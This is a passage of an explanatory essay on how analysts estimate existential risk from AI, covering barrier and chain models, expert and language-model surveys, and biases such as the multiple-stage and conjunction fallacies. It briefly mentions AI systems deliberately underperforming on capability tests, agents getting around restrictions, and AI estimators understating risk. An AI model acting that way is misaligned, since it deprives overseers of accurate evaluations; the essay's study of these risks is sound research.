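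They also warn against multiplying the probabilities of avoiding their three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each one after an AI disaster. If the three are independent, it has a 73% chance of avoiding all of them. If they always happen together, the chance is 90%, and if no two ever happen together, it is 70%. The same institutions might protect people from all three, so independence would be a poor assumption.

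### Soares: many things have to go right

For Cappelen and colleagues, one successful barrier is enough to save humanity. Nate Soares thinks that survival takes many successes at once. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Soares leaves misuse out of the figure. His list of what has to go right has three parts:

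- **The state of the world.** There must be some way to use AGI that keeps others from destroying the world with it. A leading organisation has to know of this plan, accept it and have time to carry it out, without governments getting in the way.
- **The research.** People working on alignment have to foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it. They must do much of this before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off from deploying a misaligned one.
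- **The organisation.** Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

On this view, the failures are joined by an OR gate, since any one could be enough to cause ruin. People had told Soares that his confidence made no sense because catastrophe seemed to require a long series of unlikely events. He answered that it was survival that required one.

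The obvious objection is that the items on his list are correlated. If humanity solves one of these problems, it is probably good at solving the others, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a chance of survival. Suppose ten things have to go right, and there is a 30% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each thing has a 95% chance of going right, and if it isn't, each has a 50% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each has a 63.5% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives about 1%. The correct answer is 18%, almost all of it from the case where humanity is competent.

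Soares accepts this. He says that adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, because the US government handled Covid-19 so badly. His 90% therefore depends much more on his judgement of humanity's competence than on the length of his list. Covid-19 is relevant evidence, but so are the cases Carlsmith cites, in which people cut back nuclear power and refrained from human cloning.

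A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. AI could also behave in ways nobody wants without killing everyone. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is far below what is possible, citing AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint and not a proof, which seems right because AlphaGo Zero could practise on an exact copy of the game, while no AI has an exact copy of the world to practise on.

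### Is one strong barrier enough?

If any barrier is very likely to hold, the length of Soares's list doesn't matter. A barrier with a 99% chance of stopping every route would keep the risk at or below 1%, however weak the others were. Soares partly concedes this, saying that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor teamwork or poor coordination between countries.

Most of his items are parts of a single barrier, in which a careful organisation builds an aligned AGI and uses it well. All of them are needed for that barrier to hold (an AND gate), but the barrier is only one of several ways to survive. A lasting ban or a technical plateau would make most of the list irrelevant.

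Suppose Soares is right that alignment has only a 5% chance of success. If each of Cappelen and colleagues' other three barriers still has a 50% chance of holding, the risk is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 12%. To get the risk above 90%, he would have to give each of those three less than a 2% chance. He says he is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of, but the only one he argues against at any length is the hope that an AI accident would alert people to the danger. His list supports a low probability of success for one plan, but he needs further arguments to show that ruin is nearly certain.

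Still, a barrier that looks strong on its own may be much weaker once the others have failed, because a single cause can be behind several failures. Competition between countries, for example, could easily both defeat a ban and lead companies to cut back on oversight. Cappelen and colleagues' method allows for this by using conditional probabilities, but it works only if someone who answers 50% for oversight is imagining a world in which no scientific obstacle has emerged, governments have failed to ban the research and the AI systems are already hostile.

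A barrier also has to work against every serious route to extinction. An AI system that always obeys its user is aligned in one sense, but to stop a user who wanted everyone dead, it would have to refuse some orders.

Strengthening one barrier can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to turn an accident, or a near-accident, into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. If near-accidents are persuasive enough, the conflict between the two barriers largely disappears, because the device could save the city and publicity about the near-accident could still lead to a ban.

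The conflict between control and openness is harder to avoid. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about possible AI disasters, gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted groups. This might prevent misuse, but it also concentrates power, and people who fear that want wider access and more transparency.

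## Should the links carry probabilities?

Carlsmith put a probability on every premise, and Cappelen and colleagues put one on every barrier. Barrett and Baum, Critch and Tsimerman, and Vermeer's team at RAND gave none. With probabilities, people can calculate, for example, which of two precautions lowers the risk more. But a result calculated from poor guesses can look more trustworthy than the guesses themselves.

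### The case for numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that other industries set numerical limits on risk. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. An engineer can check a design against that limit, but not against a phrase like "very rarely". Analysts can also use numbers to see which uncertain estimate affects the result most, and so where more research would be most useful.

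Murray and colleagues also think that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If analysts predict that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the damage stays level, they know their model needs correcting. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage could fit almost any result. Touzet and colleagues add that scenarios without estimates don't much help someone who has to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it.

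### From a scenario to a distribution

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage risks from AI. They developed a six-step procedure using cyberattacks as their example, for which they could measure harm in dollars.

They start by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations. They remove implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour attacks that have happened before or in which AI might make a large difference. They acknowledge that this gives familiar attacks an advantage over new ones.

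Next, the analysts divide each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but as more are added, the analysts may leave out some of the ways an attack could succeed. Experts may also imagine different attacks as they answer, in which case the combined estimate doesn't describe any of those attacks.

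The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI. The team relies on records of past attacks and asks specialists to review the figures. To test one reviewer, the team sent him twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of records.

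They then look for evidence of how much AI changes each quantity. Too few incidents involving AI are on record, so they mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark is suitable only while the best systems score well below the maximum, because near the maximum a strong system and a stronger one get about the same score.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the quantities. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they answer questions such as how likely a criminal group is to succeed at a given step if that task is the hardest its AI system can do. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and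 cybersecurity, so the team has also tried using language models in place of the experts.

The last step combines the answers. The team fits a Beta distribution to each probability. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β, and whose mean is α / (α + β). With α = 2 and β = 8, the mean is 20% and the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, which might suit an unsure expert. Raising the parameters to α = 20 and β = 80 keeps the mean at 20% but reduces the standard deviation to 4 points. The team uses a related curve for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage. Its mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the damage is most likely to be $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $9 million, the mean is $3 million.

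A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run it picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and calculates the total harm. The results of many runs form a distribution. In Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's argument, the answers in a run usually came from different people. Using one expert per run instead keeps a consistent set of views together, such as Kokotajlo's high answers to every premise.

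In a simplified case with invented numbers, twenty groups each attempt an attack five times a year. The attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and each success costs $2 million. AI then doubles the number of attempts and raises the second probability to 0.6.

- Without AI: 20 × 5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25) × $2 million = $10 million a year
- With AI: 20 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25) × $2 million = $30 million a year

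The extra attempts alone would raise the damage to $20 million, and the easier step alone would raise it to $15 million. On these numbers, a defence that limited the number of attempts would prevent more damage than one that made the second step hard again. Replacing each number with a probability distribution would also give the chance that the damage exceeds a chosen limit.

Two of the team's simplifications would be serious in a study of extinction. Analysts normally give an OR gate a "leak", a small probability that the event happens through some cause outside the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero, so their totals leave out any routes they haven't listed. The spread of their results also reflects how unsure the experts are about averages, not how much the harm varies from one attack to another. They say this probably makes the total too low if rare, extreme events cause most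 of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

### Putting a price on a story

Murray's team can estimate the risk of a scenario only after someone has thought of it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry more about catastrophes nobody has imagined. A medical regulator knows what liver damage is and only has to find out how often a drug causes it, but the list of things that could go wrong with advanced AI is incomplete. An analyst can't divide 100% of the probability among the possible outcomes without being able to describe them and tell them apart.

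Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated exchange between two groups. One group writes detailed stories about catastrophes, including what caused them and what might have limited the harm. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the writers apply what they have learned to the next round of stories. Over time, people imagine and assess more of the possible catastrophes. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an attack that has never happened, a car bomb that scattered radioactive material over part of Atlanta.

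The underlying mathematics starts with a formula that insurers use for total losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z<sub>N(t)</sub>

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a catastrophe happens once every 50 years on average and costs an average of $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. To use the formula, an underwriter needs a distribution for Z, and choosing one requires some idea of what the catastrophe would be, which the stories are meant to supply.

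Carpenter and colleagues find that it helps to keep the writers independent of the underwriters. Writers who didn't have to price their own stories would probably be less tempted to drop the strange ones. For extinction, though, the underwriters would be the weak point, because they can use records of buildings, wages and medical bills to estimate the cost of a bomb going off in a city, but have no comparable records of AI systems escaping control or of isolated survivors trying to last. The death toll is also the same in every extinction story, so they would mostly be estimating the probability, which they know least about.

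### How far these methods reach

Murray and colleagues have tested their procedure in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it would also work for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, because each can be divided into steps and causes harm that can be measured. But they note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. People can't lose control of an AI system in a world without AI, so there are no earlier cases to start from.

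The workshop paper on AI risk modelling by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a 2026 meeting of 22 experts, has a similar focus, covering catastrophic misuse and only parts of loss of control. Analysts of cyberattacks share a detailed catalogue of the steps attackers take, but nobody has produced an equivalent for loss of control. Even for cyberattacks, existing models cover only some possible scenarios. The workshop's participants suggested that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds, which are less useful to someone who needs to know how bad things could get.

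Jackson and colleagues also warn that dependence between parameters becomes harder to handle as models grow. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Most models assume that all the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Including every correlation in a ten-parameter model might mean estimating 45 more numbers, and the uncertainty in those could cancel out the benefit, which is a reason to keep models small. Carlsmith's six premises have 15 pairs, and he handled the dependence between them by using conditional probabilities.

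In their model of loss of control, Murray and colleagues assume that tests reveal what AI systems can do. If testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or if the system deliberately performs badly, every estimate that depends on the tests will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this shared cause of error to affect the result more than any other parameter.

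### Could anyone show that an extinction estimate is wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf demanded that scientific claims be falsifiable in a CNN story that Scripps News republished. Her demand seems to conflict with Murray's view that numbers make claims easier to falsify, but the two have different events in mind. Cyberattacks cause damage every year, so a bad forecast soon becomes obvious. Extinction would leave nobody to check the forecast, and survival would refute only a forecast that extinction was certain.

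Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%, and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome 99% and the second 90%, so the result favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. Fifty independent risks of this kind would easily show which forecaster was more accurate, because the chance that none happened would be 61% if each had a probability of 1%, but only 0.5% if each had a probability of 10%. Extinction by 2100 is a single event, however, so these forecasts can't be tested that way.

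Khlaaf's objection applies to confident numbers, but it applies at least as much to vague words, because "AI could well kill everyone" is no easier to test than "10%". Claims about single links are often testable, such as Vermeer's claim that the world has too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Eric Xing, a computer scientist, told CNN that legislation needs a "chain of physical evidence" with measurable consequences. Splitting the question is a way to look for that evidence, whether or not the links carry probabilities.

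Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, challenge the numbers more directly in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no tested theory from which to derive a probability. Forecasters must therefore use personal judgement, and nobody can measure how accurate it is for such a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not rely on the resulting figures.

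This is a strong argument against treating a figure such as Evan Hubinger's 10% as a measurement. It is weaker against numbers for the early links, where analysts have experiments and some records. It is also weaker against using numbers to find out where people disagree, as Carlsmith's reviewers did. A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much to spend on precautions. Spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or the precautions don't work, so even that decision involves a rough judgement of the odds.

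Vermeer, who also distrusts such forecasts, had his team judge only what was possible. The drawback is clearest in the pathogen case, where "cannot rule out" is compatible with a risk of one in ten or one in a billion, which would justify very different precautions.

### Planning without probabilities

Planners can also use scenarios to choose precautions without first deciding which scenario is most likely. In robust decision making, a method developed in the early 2000s, they test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. Suppose we score two plans out of 100 for how well they work in each of three futures, using invented numbers.

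| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B | 60 | 55 | 50 |

If future 1 has a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, plan A has the higher average score, 75 to 58.5. Someone who doesn't trust the 80% might choose plan B because it never does badly. If futures 2 and 3 are equally likely, plan A has the higher average only when the probability of future 1 is above about 56%. Planners who agree that future 1's probability is below that can choose plan B without agreeing on an exact figure.

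In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the method to governments. They think ranking risks by likelihood leads planners to prepare for the wrong thing. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could pass on. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year.

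Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety. They use four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyberattacks involving AI. For each class they pick three features with two options each and look for scenarios that match each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has repeatedly improved itself. When several scenarios fit the same combination, they take the more severe ones.

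For each scenario, they then judge which capabilities a government would need, whether it could use them in time, whether they would work, whether they would harm others, and whether anything could replace them. In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, which suggests that a government could start with these before agreeing on the odds. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing the deployment of an AI system. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them.

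Mengesha and colleagues present these results as an illustration, since the ratings are mostly informed guesses by a small team. They also acknowledge that leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral. If every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios determines the answer. For example, the US government once used 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, so a capability useful only against terrorism would have helped in 80% of the scenarios. The method also gives a ranking but not a budget, and it can't estimate how likely extinction is.

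Fixed requirements are another way to avoid estimating the probability of the worst outcome. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with guarantees against certain unacceptable events. A rule that an AI system must never be able to cause extinction would need no such estimate. However, an engineer would have to prove that the system met the rule, and current AI systems are too opaque for that.

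### How good are the existing estimates?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, made forecasts, exchanged arguments over several months and revised their answers. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the 2023 report by Karger and colleagues, found that the groups still disagreed after these discussions, with a median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 of about 3% among the AI experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters.

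By 2025, many of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, found that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that people's accuracy had little to do with how high they put the long-term risks. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

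These results are a reason to distrust forecasts that put powerful AI far in the future, so they affect the first links of most routes. They are much weaker evidence about the later links, because doing well at a mathematics competition has little connection with whether people could keep control of an AI system or survive an attack. We also can't tell from these results whether 3% or 0.4% is closer to the truth.

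*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study covering a shorter period. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm.

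On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the figure fell from about 17% to 9%.

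These are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. In the study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that the 2022 tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths, and that forecasts from it and a related project ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added up to show that disaster is nearly certain, because many of the risks overlap and one event could count under several.

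Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief. Their participants were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The study's confidence interval for the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it reflects only variation among the experts who answered and doesn't account for errors they share. The study is better evidence about priorities than about probabilities, although the top five risks have almost identical average severity scores, from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

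Agreement is even less informative when the answers have a common source. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each model answered five times at every available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

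The models' agreement doesn't make 10% more credible than the researchers' scattered answers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained them, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If many models learned from the same published polls, their 241 answers may add little information to those polls. Estimates rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because more capable models assess the danger better, but price is only a rough guide to ability, and differences in training might also explain the pattern.

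The study is a reason for caution about Murray's attempt to replace scarce experts with language models. Murray's simulated experts gave consistent answers about cyberattacks and agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues object that using AI systems to estimate the risk from AI is circular, especially if future systems have a reason to make the risk look small. Kauk's question also had no deadline, so humanity's continued survival could never show that the models' answer was too high.

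### What would settle the matter

The best test would be for analysts to publish forecasts for many individual links before the results are known. Murray and colleagues want to do this for experiments that compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. One of their models predicts that a certain kind of ransomware attack will become much more common once AI systems master a particular benchmark, and they expect security companies to notice the increase. A failed prediction would count against the model, but a successful one would be harder to interpret because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

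Forecasters could do the same for loss of control by predicting how often AI agents will get around restrictions in tests, how quickly their developers will notice, and whether new safeguards will reduce the number of cases. If people who did well on these questions also tended to agree about extinction, their estimates would deserve more weight. But in the tournament, short-term accuracy had little connection with long-term views. Kauk suggests checking whether language models would still answer about 10% if developers removed published estimates from the training data.

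None of these tests would cover the final link, the chance that nobody survives a worldwide catastrophe. Estimates of that chance will continue to depend on physical limits and judgement, so it is more honest to give a range than a single figure. The range may still be narrow enough for a decision. Suppose a precaution cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8.3 billion people now alive, it would save an expected 3.3 million of them if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% is right, and about 25 million if the experts' 3% is. Either figure would justify a large expense, so the two groups could agree to pay for the precaution without agreeing on the risk. They would first need evidence that it cut the risk by a tenth, which depends on the link it is meant to break.

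## Does splitting a scenario distort the estimate?

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, suspected that multiplying a long chain of premises gives too low a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy and thinks people should give up the method. Psychologists have also found that people often make the opposite error, giving an event a higher probability when it is described in more detail. Which error occurs depends on how the analyst splits the question.

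### Six stages to a nomination

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists the six stages Silver said Trump would have to get through: the early free-for-all, heavier scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of candidates, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each.

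0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6%

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. If he had a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put it at 75%. He won. In September 2015, Silver had raised his estimate only to about 5%, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*. He later said, "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake," as quoted in Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*.

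Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. Arbital accepts that a low starting figure may have been reasonable and places the error in the estimates for the later stages. Under Silver's estimates, Trump would have at most a 50% chance at each remaining stage, even after winning early contests and outlasting most of his rivals. But a candidate who has done all that is probably much stronger than he looked in August.

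If only the last two stages are corrected, to 75% together, and the first four stay at 50% each, the forecast rises to just 4.7%. To get much higher, Silver would have had to raise his numbers from the second stage on. For example, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90% multiply to 12%. The market's 75% also isn't quite the figure he should have used, because traders in March knew how Trump had won and against whom, while Silver in August could only suppose that he had somehow got through the earlier stages.

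### Why the product can come out too low

People tend to judge a later stage using their current view of the world, even though the earlier stages may have shown that view to be wrong. Even those who know this usually adjust too little, because an imagined surprise affects them less than a real one. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Silver expected a convention fight in the sixth stage, but it never took place because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth. A doubter can also always think of another stage to add.

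Moderate answers also distort the estimate. Suppose each stage has a 90% chance given the ones before it, but a cautious analyst writes 80%. Few readers would object to 80% at any single stage, but with six stages the product is 26% instead of 53%, and with ten it is 11% instead of 35%. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who avoids confident answers can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, and he calls the approach "a doomed methodology".

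However, the same habit makes the product too high when the links are unlikely. If three links each have a 5% chance and the analyst assigns 20% to each, the product is 0.8%, which is 64 times the correct figure of 0.0125%. So the fallacy doesn't show that every staged estimate of extinction is too low. A critic who says an estimate is too low has to argue that its links are likelier than the analyst thinks.

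Analysts also have good reasons to avoid extreme answers. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment in which people picked the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 10 to 1 (91%), they were right 66% of the time. At 1,000 to 1, they were right 81% of the time. If analysts are this overconfident about the links of a scenario, lowering their answers will improve the product, and it makes the product worse only when their confidence was justified. Arbital points out that readers who know such studies are especially likely to accept a staged estimate that is too low, because probabilities of 80% and then 90% sound arrogant to them.

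Without past forecasts to check, an analyst can't tell whether the estimates for the last steps toward extinction should be bolder or more cautious.

### Is the method itself at fault?

The chain rule is a theorem, so it gives the right answer if the conditional probabilities are right. Errors come from the numbers people put in, or from treating an optional step as necessary.

Jeff Kaufman had a personal reason to defend the method, since Yudkowsky's other example of its failure was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman says that he wanted cryonics to work, and that he would have signed up if his model had reached a probability he had set beforehand. He concedes that the model had faults. But he thinks that people have little to go on when they face a large,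 uncertain question, and that listing the steps makes them think each one through. He adds that it helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do.

Yudkowsky's two examples can't show how often the method fails. Only one has a known outcome, because nobody knows yet whether cryonics works. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong forum post, makes the wider claim that staged estimates come out systematically low even when people multiply conditional probabilities. It gives AI takeover as an example of a question that people estimate this way. Its author was 75% confident that the post was largely correct. The post's claim is about how people behave, so testing it means comparing many staged forecasts with what happened.

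### Five links with a hidden cause

Ignoring dependence can produce a large error even if every number is accurate on its own. Suppose a route has five links, each with an overall probability of 50%. If the links are independent, the probability of the whole route is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 3.1%.

Now suppose that a hidden factor affects all five. It might be whether developers ever learn to understand what their AI systems are trying to do. If they don't, every link has a 90% chance, and if they do, every link has a 10% chance. Both cases are equally likely, so each link still has an overall probability of 50%. But the probability of the route is the average of the two cases:

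(0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.1<sup>5</sup>) / 2 = (0.59049 + 0.00001) / 2 ≈ 29.5%

The correct answer is more than nine times the first one. An analyst can reach it by applying the chain rule with the right conditional probabilities, without splitting the calculation into two cases.

| Link | Probability overall | Probability given the earlier links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89.0% |
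| 4 | 50% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 90.0% |
| **Product** | **3.1%** | **29.5%** |

The probability of a link rises most at the second link. The dangerous case starts with a 50% chance of being true. Once the first link has happened, that chance rises to 90%, so the second link has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two links the dangerous case is almost certain, so later links hardly change the probabilities.

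An analyst who knew about the dependence but underestimated it might write 50% for the first link and 70% for each of the others. The product would be 12%, still less than half the correct figure. Arbital describes this kind of insufficient adjustment.

Engineers have made the same mistake. Slovic and colleagues report that a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core, because their control cables ran too close together. If each system had a one in 100 chance of being out of action, independently of the others, the chance of losing all five at once would be one in ten billion.

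Dependence can also make a route less likely. Suppose a route needs a serious AI accident and then a failure by governments to restrict AI. Each event has an overall probability of 50%, but governments fail only 20% of the time after an accident, compared with 80% of the time without one. Multiplying the overall figures gives 25%, but the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Carlsmith's warning shots would have this kind of effect. A real route could contain both kinds of dependence, so an analyst can't correct for dependence just by raising every number.

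When the links are things that must go right for humanity to survive, as in Soares's list, ignoring a shared cause makes the estimated risk too high.

### Why detailed stories are persuasive

People who judge a scenario as a whole, without multiplying the probabilities of its parts, make a different mistake. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, describes a test of 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year.

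The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and only 0.14% for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. In a similar test on 245 students, the estimate was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

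Their explanation is that a cause makes an effect easier to believe. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and the high answer raises their estimate for both events together, even though the invasion is unlikely.

No individual forecaster contradicted himself, since different people answered the two questions. Those who read about Poland had learned of a way for relations to collapse that the others may not have considered. If so, the group that read about Poland may have reasoned sensibly, while the other group's estimate was too low. Experts asked about "extinction caused by AI" without a description of how it might happen could underestimate the risk for the same reason.

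Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. They warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability. One reason is the conjunction fallacy. Another is that scenarios make an outcome reached through a sequence of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a takeover by one clever AI makes a better story than a long list of accidents, any of which could cause extinction.

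*Conjunction Fallacy*, another LessWrong post, applies the lesson to futurism and suggests counting the details in your favourite futurist's predictions. The lesson also applies to Critch and Tsimerman's stories of omnicide, because each added detail, such as robotics companies going to war with their own governments, makes that exact story less probable.

### Listing more routes raises the total

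*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) turned such results into a general account of how people judge probability. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they may give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently, which standard probability theory does not allow. Unpacking a description, or naming the possibilities it contains, usually raises the probability people give it, while unpacking the alternative lowers it.

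In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. The doctors read a short description of a young woman with pain in her lower abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above". The other half did the same with a list that named three more diagnoses.

The possibilities outside the first two diagnoses were the same for both groups, but doctors with the short list gave them a 50% probability, while those with the long list gave them a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, one of the two diagnoses on both lists, was given a 31% probability with the short list and 16% with the long one.

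In this case the longer list may have improved the estimates by reminding doctors of illnesses they had overlooked. A second test showed that naming a possibility can also inflate its probability when nobody has forgotten anything. Redelmeier and colleagues described a man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv, and asked each of them about one of four outcomes:

- He dies during this hospital stay: 14%
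- He leaves hospital but dies within a year: 26%
- He lives for between one and ten years: 55%
- He lives for more than ten years: 69%

The four outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. The average answers added up to 164%.

Both effects are likely when people estimate each route to extinction separately. If five groups of experts each judged one of Critch and Tsimerman's five classes of omnicide, the sum of their estimates could be well above what any of the groups would give for omnicide as a whole. Some of the increase might be a real improvement, because people would consider routes they would otherwise have missed. The rest would come from the extra attention that each named route gets. The total doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

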